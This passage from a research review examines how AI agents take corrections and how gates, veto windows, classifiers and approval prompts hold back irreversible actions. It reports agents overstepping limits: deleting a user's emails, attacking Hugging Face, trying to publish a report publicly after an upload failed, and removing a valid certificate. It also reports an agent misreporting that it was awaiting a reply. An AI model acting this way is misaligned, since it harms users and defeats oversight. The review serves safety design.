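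All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it was real. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and adds no independent evidence. Users can usually restore trashed emails for some time, so the deletions may not have become irreversible until well after they happened.

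### How fast a clarification loses its value

A message that the agent reads at once can still be too late if the agent has already acted on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a limit on what a clarification is worth at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the agent's commitment, defined as the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this definition makes a clarification worthless after one action if that action depended on it. The bound makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the task's dependent work that the agent has already done. If a clarification at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, it is worth at most 20 points once half of that work is done. The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo its work, which is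 true of a payment but usually not of a draft.

Gulati and colleagues expected information about goals and background context to lose its value early, because goals and context shape every later action. They expected the value of missing inputs, such as which data file to use, to decline more slowly, because these inputs affect only the steps that need the data.

The study tested this by running four language models on 84 task variants with some information removed, for more than 6,000 runs. In some runs the agent had the full instructions from the start, and in others it never got the missing part. In the rest, a message supplied it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average length of a fully informed run. The agent could not ask for the information, so the results measure the effect of timing rather than the agent's skill at asking. The table gives the proportion of cases in which at least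 one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks with software tools and for code repairs.

| Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Context, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
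| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Context, code repair | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool tasks, clarifying the goal added 38 points at 10% of the run, 10 points at 30% and nothing by 70%. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a clarification at 10% came at the first or second action. Providing context lost its value just as early, but that result is based on only five combinations of task and model.

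Gulati and colleagues conclude that input clarifications keep their value until about halfway through a run. The tool tasks support this only weakly. Knowing the input from the start added 24 points, but learning it 30% of the way through added only 3, a smaller share of the full benefit than goal clarifications kept at that stage. A third set of tasks, in a simulated company, fits the conclusion better, although success rates were low throughout.

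Gulati and colleagues also claim in the abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. But in the code repairs, clarifying the goal at 90% of the run still added 25 points, and clarifying the input added 12. Late corrections probably still helped because an agent can rewrite code until submitting it. The researchers searched for a point of no return, the latest time at which a clarification still gave a statistically significant benefit. They found one, at 30% of the run, only for tasks that fail without the missing information. For other tasks, the benefit declined without a clear cutoff.

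When agents could ask for clarification themselves, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of the simulated company tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The tool tasks suggest that these points are late for a question about the goal, but in the simulated company, clarifying the goal made no measurable difference at any time.

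### Agents that have already settled

A correction may also fail because the agent has settled on an interpretation and no longer revises it. Mehta and Datta (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026) call this premature commitment when it prevents a useful revision. They looked for signs of settling in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They ran a question-answering agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its hidden states at the same step across runs. The more similar the states were at the fourth step, the less the runs tended to vary in length (correlation −0.35). Two other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern.

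This signal shows whether the agent has settled on an answer, not whether the answer is right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A monitor that treated high similarity as a sign of confidence would therefore approve many consistent mistakes.

The signal has problems even as a measure of settling. Retrieving the same documents is enough to make the hidden states of different runs similar, and the correlation disappeared once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text retrieved. It was also absent on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. When they told the agent to commit to a strategy, its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its answers were no more accurate. They never sent a correction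 to a settled agent, so whether it would ignore one is untested.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from the records of 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed in the outcome was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

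Wang and colleagues describe a run in which such an error persisted. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, which leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered, so the 88% is not a general rate at which agents ignore corrections. A language model also did the annotation, and deciding which message contradicted which error takes judgement.

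### Late, outdated and repeated results

Corrections are harder to handle when several agents work at once. A main agent can delegate subtasks and keep working while other agents do them, and the work may have changed by the time a result comes back. Suppose one agent reports that all tests pass, and another then edits the code. The report is still in the main agent's context, but it applies only to the earlier version of the code, and the main agent can't tell that from the report alone.

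Zeng and colleagues built 200 tasks in which a result reaches an AI agent late. Their software holds the result back until the main agent has reached a chosen point, then delivers it without any hint about what it affects. In one task, the official details of an invoice arrive after the agent has already checked its summary table, so it has to revise the entry. In another, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement at $42, and the agent should leave the agreement unchanged. Always trusting the latest message would work in the first task but fail in the second.

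They scored each response from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to how the agent handled the result and to the final outcome:

| What happens | Average of nine agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritative result arrives late | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| An outdated result arrives after a newer one | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Two results conflict | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| The same result arrives twice | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| Another agent fails at its subtask | 12.2 | 35.8 |

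Programs written with knowledge of the right response scored above 96, so the tasks are solvable. Some of the low scores come from agents ending their runs before the result arrives, which earns a zero, rather than from mishandled messages. In one run, the main agent gave its final answer while a plan it needed was still in another agent's workspace, and the shutdown then cancelled that agent.

When the main agent instead got all the results at once after every subtask had finished, average task success rose from 26.0% to 29.7%. All nine agents improved, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The other agents ran again in each condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Telling the main agent to rebuild its remaining plan after every result raised the scores of three agents by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

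Labelling each shared document with a version number makes outdated information easier to recognise. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method that computer processors use to keep their copies of the same data consistent. When one agent changes a document, the other agents' copies become invalid, and they have to fetch the new version before using it. The design also limits the number of steps for which an agent may work from an old copy. Parakhin checked these rules on a small formal model with three agents, and his simulations measured how much less text the agents processed, rather than how well they did at real tasks. An agent also needs to check the version just before any irreversible action, because a limit of five steps, for example, would still let it make a payment from an old copy on the third step.

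### Missing and damaged messages

Some corrections never arrive, or arrive incomplete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents on 100 tasks. In their sequential arrangement, a worker agent gathers evidence and passes it to a verifier, which passes its result to an agent that makes the final decision. Their flat arrangement adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent.

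Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722, or 20.7%, gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. The share depended on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message repeated | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

A workflow that is waiting for a message can detect that it hasn't arrived, but an incomplete message ends the wait and the next agent continues. The count of zero missed deadlines doesn't rule out late corrections. The paying agent in the hypothetical pipeline wasn't waiting for a correction, so no deadline would have revealed the pending one.

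Task success under these faults was 53.0% in the flat arrangement and 3.3% in the sequential one. The gap depends heavily on the faults chosen. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment damaged the handover of evidence, and the flat arrangement also sends that evidence by a second, undamaged route. When Zhou and colleagues damaged an earlier message, before the routes split, the two arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. Their definition of success also lowers the sequential figure, since on some tasks a correct answer counted as a failure if its supporting evidence had not arrived intact.

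Whether a run recovered from a lost message depended on whether the agent would look again. In one group of tasks, the worker read web pages in a loop. Zhou and colleagues deleted one of its observations in 110 runs without the second route. In 82 of them the worker later obtained another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. When the loss came at the handover, after the loop had ended, the information was in effect unrecoverable, and all 110 runs failed.

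Checking for missing evidence helps if the agent can fetch that evidence again from an undamaged source. In a small test with the sequential arrangement, this protection raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18, but no runs succeeded when the same fault also damaged the replacement. Sending a second copy of the same wrong evidence doesn't help either.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then the attack had been over for a week, so OpenAI could contain the agents but could not prevent the attack.

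METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person over eight days without a break, far longer than the attack lasted. Anyone who wants to step in during such a run needs a program to pick out the messages worth reading.

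## Holding an irreversible action until warnings can arrive

In the hypothetical pipeline, a pause before the payment would have kept the money out of the wrong account, which a faster correction could not have done. A pause delays the point of no return, and for some actions it is the only remedy because they take effect as soon as they start.

### Acts that leave no time to react

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a theorem about such actions. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their model, an AI agent commits irreversible acts, such as executing an oversized trade, at random moments and at an average rate Λ. The probability of at least one such act in a period of length T is

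P = 1 − e<sup>−ΛT</sup>

At a rate of 0.01 per day, the probability over 30 days is about 26%. The formula does not include the number of monitors, how often they check or how readily they raise an alarm, so changing these does not change the probability. Only lowering Λ reduces it, which means removing the agent's ability to take the action. Halving Λ reduces the probability to about 14%.

The theorem assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call commit exogeneity. Under this assumption, the act takes no time, and its rate depends only on which actions the agent has available, not on what monitors and operators do while the agent runs. A monitor therefore learns of the act only as it happens, so the lead time is zero and any response comes too late. The theorem then follows almost immediately. In simulation, Nagaraj and Lee found the same probability under every monitoring policy, but they drew the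 times of the acts independently of the policy, so the simulation illustrates the assumption without testing it.

The assumption does not hold for a gate, because a gate checks a tool call before execution. If a check stopped 90% of harmful requests, the rate in the example would fall to 0.001 per day and the 30-day probability to about 3%. Nagaraj and Lee agree that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged commit makes the rate partly controllable, and that control improves as the interval grows past the time needed to detect and react. They class these intervals as prevention, because the intervals change what the agent can do, and reserve "runtime control" for monitoring without such intervals.

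The theorem holds under that classification, but monitoring can still prevent irreversible harm if a monitor or an operator has time to intervene and does so.

### Removing the action or asking for consent

Designers can create the interval, or avoid the need for one, in several ways:

| Mechanism | If nobody answers | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the action | No answer needed | Loss of legitimate uses | The agent gets the same result by another route |
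| Require consent | The action doesn't happen | Waiting and interruptions | Approval out of habit |
| Veto window | The action goes ahead | A delay for each held action | An absent or slow reviewer |
| Rehearsal without effects | Depends on the rule for unclear results | An extra run or check | Real conditions that differ from the rehearsal |
| Two-stage commit | Cancellation at first, a deadlock later | Locked records | A breakdown between the stages |
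| Undo or compensation | The harm stands | Backups and repair work | Effects that nobody can reverse |

Removal suits actions that the task never requires. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading desk that enforces a size limit before orders reach the exchange, so an agent cannot send an order above the limit. A company can also withhold the passwords to its live systems from a coding agent. Neither measure takes up a reviewer's time. But a limit on single orders doesn't prevent a large loss from many small ones unless the total has a limit too.

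Agents may also look for a way around a restriction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to try alternative paths after a refusal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A program that checks the agent's actions blocked the attempt.

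Requiring consent keeps an action available but delays it until a person approves it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends three stages: rules that always block certain actions, rules that always allow others, and a person who decides the rest. Designers sort actions by reversibility and stakes, two of the Partnership on AI's criteria. Categories that are too coarse cause safe actions to be stopped, while overly fine ones need constant maintenance.

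The request also needs to show the person what is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish three reasons for an agent to pause. It may lack information (a request to "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah or how much), confirmation that an earlier step worked, or authority to make a binding commitment. The agent asks for explicit approval only in the last case. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, their gate blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised scenarios was 75–92%, so the gate also obstructed some legitimate work.

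### The veto window

If the person doesn't respond, an action proceeds under a veto window but not under a rule that requires approval. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included both arrangements in their ten-level scale of automation, published in 1978 in a report on undersea robots. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, in the wording now in common use, it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. At level 7, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, which is too late if the act is irreversible. Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. The navy's command by negation is close to level 6.

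Experiments have not found either management by consent or management by exception to be better in general. In one simulation, an operator supervised four unmanned aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to the destruction of more friendly targets. Operators who worked this way showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. In another simulation, in which remotely operated vehicles searched for targets, Ruff and colleagues (2002) found that management by consent did better than both management by exception and manual control.

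The friendly-fire result is more relevant to irreversible actions. A veto window saves time on every ordinary action and causes harm in the few cases where the operator should object but does not, so a good average score can hide the failures a designer wants to prevent.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied the difficulty from the supervisor's side. They prepared controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a proposed system in which aircraft choose more of their own routes and controllers deal only with exceptions. These controllers face the same tradeoff between evidence and time as the designer of an alert. A veto window guarantees a minimum amount of time but doesn't remove the tradeoff.

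### Rehearsal and SafeCommit

A rehearsal shows the probable effects of an action before it is taken. A deletion command can list the files it would remove, and a program can display its proposed changes to a document without saving them, which gives the reviewer better evidence. However, a rehearsal does not show every effect. Rehearsing an email shows its recipient and text but not what the recipient will do with it. The situation may also change between the rehearsal and the real action, so the interval should be short.

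Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, propose a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Their concern is an agent that acts on stale or false memories. In their example, the agent's memory contains a note that a folder is disposable and an address to which it should report. There are at least three possibilities:

- The note and the address are both still correct.
- Someone has since turned the folder into shared storage, so deleting it would destroy other people's work.
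- The address is outdated or an attacker planted it, so the report would go to the wrong person.

SafeCommit allows an action only if it is safe in every possibility that the evidence has not ruled out. Here neither the deletion nor the email passes. The agent then looks for an easy check that could rule out the possibility making the action unsafe, such as looking up who owns the folder. A general "are you sure?" might not rule it out. If no useful check remains, the agent waits, asks somebody or gives up.

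To decide which possibilities to keep, the program scores how badly each one fits the evidence, for example because a record is old or conflicts with a recent tool result. It discards those that score above a threshold. The designers set the threshold on past cases with known answers, so that the true state survives with probability of at least 1 − α. An unsafe action can then pass only if the true state is missing from the list, which gives

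P(unsafe action) ≤ α

This assumes that the true state was on the list to begin with. If it was absent with probability β, the bound becomes

P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the bound is 14.5%, so most of the remaining risk would come from possibilities that are not on the list.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator with α at 5%:

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Cases without any action | Average checks |
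|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported possibility | 41.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one possibility at random, then act | 4.8% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 0% | 0.55 |

A single check of a random possibility accounted for most of the improvement, reducing unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8%. The full method removed about another two percentage points. Without checks, the rule was just as safe but left more than half of the cases undone. The simulator always included the true state on the initial list, so β was zero by design, and it identified without error which actions were safe in each state. A real agent has to work out the possible states and the safe actions from incomplete records. Akewar and Ranjan present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

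### Two-stage commit

Databases have long used a two-phase commit when one transaction changes records in several places. A coordinating program asks each database to prepare its change and confirm that it can complete it. If they all confirm, the coordinator tells them to proceed. If any database replies that it cannot, or does not reply in time, the coordinator cancels the whole transaction. The transaction becomes irreversible only when the coordinator decides to proceed, so an objection before then can still stop every part of it.

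The databases keep the affected records locked between the two stages, and other work on those records has to wait. If the coordinator breaks down after a database has confirmed, that database can neither proceed nor cancel safely on its own, because it has no record of what the coordinator told the others to do. The records can stay locked until the coordinator recovers.

An agent can work in the same two steps by drafting an email and sending it later, or by moving files to a holding folder before deleting them. A veto window fits between the steps. However, a database's confirmation shows only that the change is possible, and two banks can both be ready to make a payment to the wrong account. The second step therefore needs its own check, using the latest information.

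### Repair after the action

The last mechanism is to let the action happen and then try to reverse it. Sometimes the original state can be restored, as with a file in a recycle bin. Otherwise there may be a compensating action, such as a refund, which doesn't make up for the time the customer went without the money.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that has an agent repair its own mistakes. After a step that uses certain tools, the agent checks whether the step caused an incident matching a written description, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the agent follows repair instructions, ends the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future.

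Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% for detection, repair and the prevention of repeats. They tested coding agents, agents in a simulated household and agents that use a web browser. Their system raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks in the household and browser tests. But the repair rate leaves out incidents classified as unrepairable. In the coding tests, only 7 of 25 types of incident, or 122 of 567 cases, counted as repairable, and the agents repaired all 122. The other 18 types included deleting sensitive files and posting such files online. Some of these classifications seem too strict, since a programmer could correct a faulty random seed. But if an agent deleted a file that had no backup, the system could only help prevent the next deletion.

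In the coding tests, the check took an average of 6.9 seconds and the repair another 10.5. A sensitive file in an unprotected folder would therefore stay exposed for about 17 seconds, and deleting the exposed version would not undo the leak if someone had already copied it. Safe tasks in the household and browser tests took about 1.4 times as long with the system running. When a language model wrote the repair instructions, some were impossible to follow, such as "restore deleted file".

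### False warnings that trigger damage

A false warning can cause harm if it prompts an irreversible correction. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem.

Their benchmark has 365 tasks, and each scored run starts from work that has passed verification. The agent then receives an accusation that the work is faulty, with no instructions for fixing it. The files contain evidence that supports the existing work, but the facts needed to settle the matter are in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for those facts. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a connection problem. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the existing one cuts off every secure connection to the site. GPT-5.6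 Sol acknowledged this but still removed the certificate.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of its runs, and in more than half of those it did so after citing the evidence supporting the work. Agents were less likely to defend work they had just completed and verified than earlier work with saved evidence.

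Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs:

| Remedy | Runs that damaged correct work | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | – |
| Written rule that requires new evidence before any reversal | 13.2% | 69% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 72% |
| The same gate, active only after signs of a mistaken confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 74% |

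The gate held each destructive call until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time. It worked even when the agent had accepted the blame. The written rule did nearly as well in this test, but unlike the gate, it depends on the agent following it. The third remedy's slight advantage is less certain to carry over to real work, because the benchmark supplied the signals that activated it.

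Every accusation in the experiment was false, so it doesn't measure how much a gate delays justified corrections. For a rough calculation, suppose half of all accusations are false and the gate delays every justified correction. Since the gate prevented damage in 30 of every 100 false accusations, it is worthwhile if damaging correct work is more than about 3.3 times as bad as delaying a justified correction. If only one accusation in ten is false, damaging correct work must be more than 30 times as bad. The gate is clearly right for removing a security certificate, but not for an urgent correction such as stopping a payment. A gate on only irreversible actions would let that correction through, though, because stopping a payment is reversible.

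### What approval prompts catch

Holding an action for human approval works only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they judge a proposal more critically when they see it as a whole. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

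In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

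Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have raised the rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier had let through.

Anthropic published these figures about its own product when it made the classifier the default for most subscribers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer would be with a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

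Reports of real damage also point to a problem with prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

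People also hand over more control with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

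Supervising by interruption is sensible for reversible work, but it offers little protection against an irreversible action, which may be over before the user reacts. Safety may also be a minor reason for these interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

The best argument for selective gates is that few actions need one. In a sample of about a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a gate required the user's approval only for those, the fiftieth prompt would come after about 6,250 actions instead of 50. Fatigue would set in much more slowly, and each prompt would be more likely to matter. Claude estimated the 0.8% by judging single calls without seeing the whole session, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Claude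 also judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, but Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

Approving everything inside a sandbox, a sealed-off working environment, also cuts the number of prompts, by 84% according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Cursor, whose code editor has a similar classifier, reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got through.

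Asking people to approve every action therefore adds little protection, and less with each prompt. It is a better use of their attention to have a classifier check every action and people review only the few that are irreversible. This fails if the classifier mistakes an irreversible action for a routine one. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning copies of a project on their own computer, and the agent starts deleting the shared ones as well.

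### How long the window should be

A veto window must be long enough for the slowest reviewers it is meant to accommodate. In a hypothetical company, half of the reviewers notice an announcement and decide within 30 seconds, and 95% do so within 90. Delivering the announcement and cancelling the action take another 3 seconds, so the window has to last 93 seconds for 95% of objections to arrive in time. If the response times follow a lognormal distribution, it has to last about 145 seconds for 99% to arrive in time.

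Suppose the company's agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, at 3 seconds each, for a total of 50 minutes. The delay depends almost entirely on how many actions it holds:

| Actions held | 93-second window | 145-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| All | 26 hours | 40 hours |

Holding 1% of actions makes the run about a third longer, which is tolerable for most office work, but holding all of them would make the agent useless. The delay shrinks if the agent can do other work in the meantime, or if reviewers can release an action early. With early release, the average wait would be about 40 seconds, so ten held actions would add less than seven minutes. But early release could lead reviewers to approve actions out of habit, which is what made the permission prompts ineffective.

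Whether a veto window is safe enough depends on the remaining 5% of reviewers, who don't answer in time. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 held actions are harmful, and reviewers who do answer always judge correctly. With a veto window, an average of 0.5 harmful actions go ahead. If the company requires consent instead, no harmful actions go ahead, but an average of 49.5 harmless ones are stuck until somebody answers. Consent is better if one harmful action is more than 99 times as bad as one stalled action. Deleting a database without a backup easily meets that threshold, but sending a meeting reminder probably doesn't. The calculation also assumes that 95% of reviewers answer in time whenever the agent runs. If nobody is on duty at night, every held action goes ahead when its veto window expires.

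Real reviewers do not always judge correctly, and this affects how many harmful actions are prevented much more than the length of the window does. If reviewers recognise only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a 93-second window prevents 12.9% of all harmful actions and a 145-second window prevents 13.5%. If a clearer description of the consequences raised recognition to 50%, the 93-second window would prevent 47.5%.
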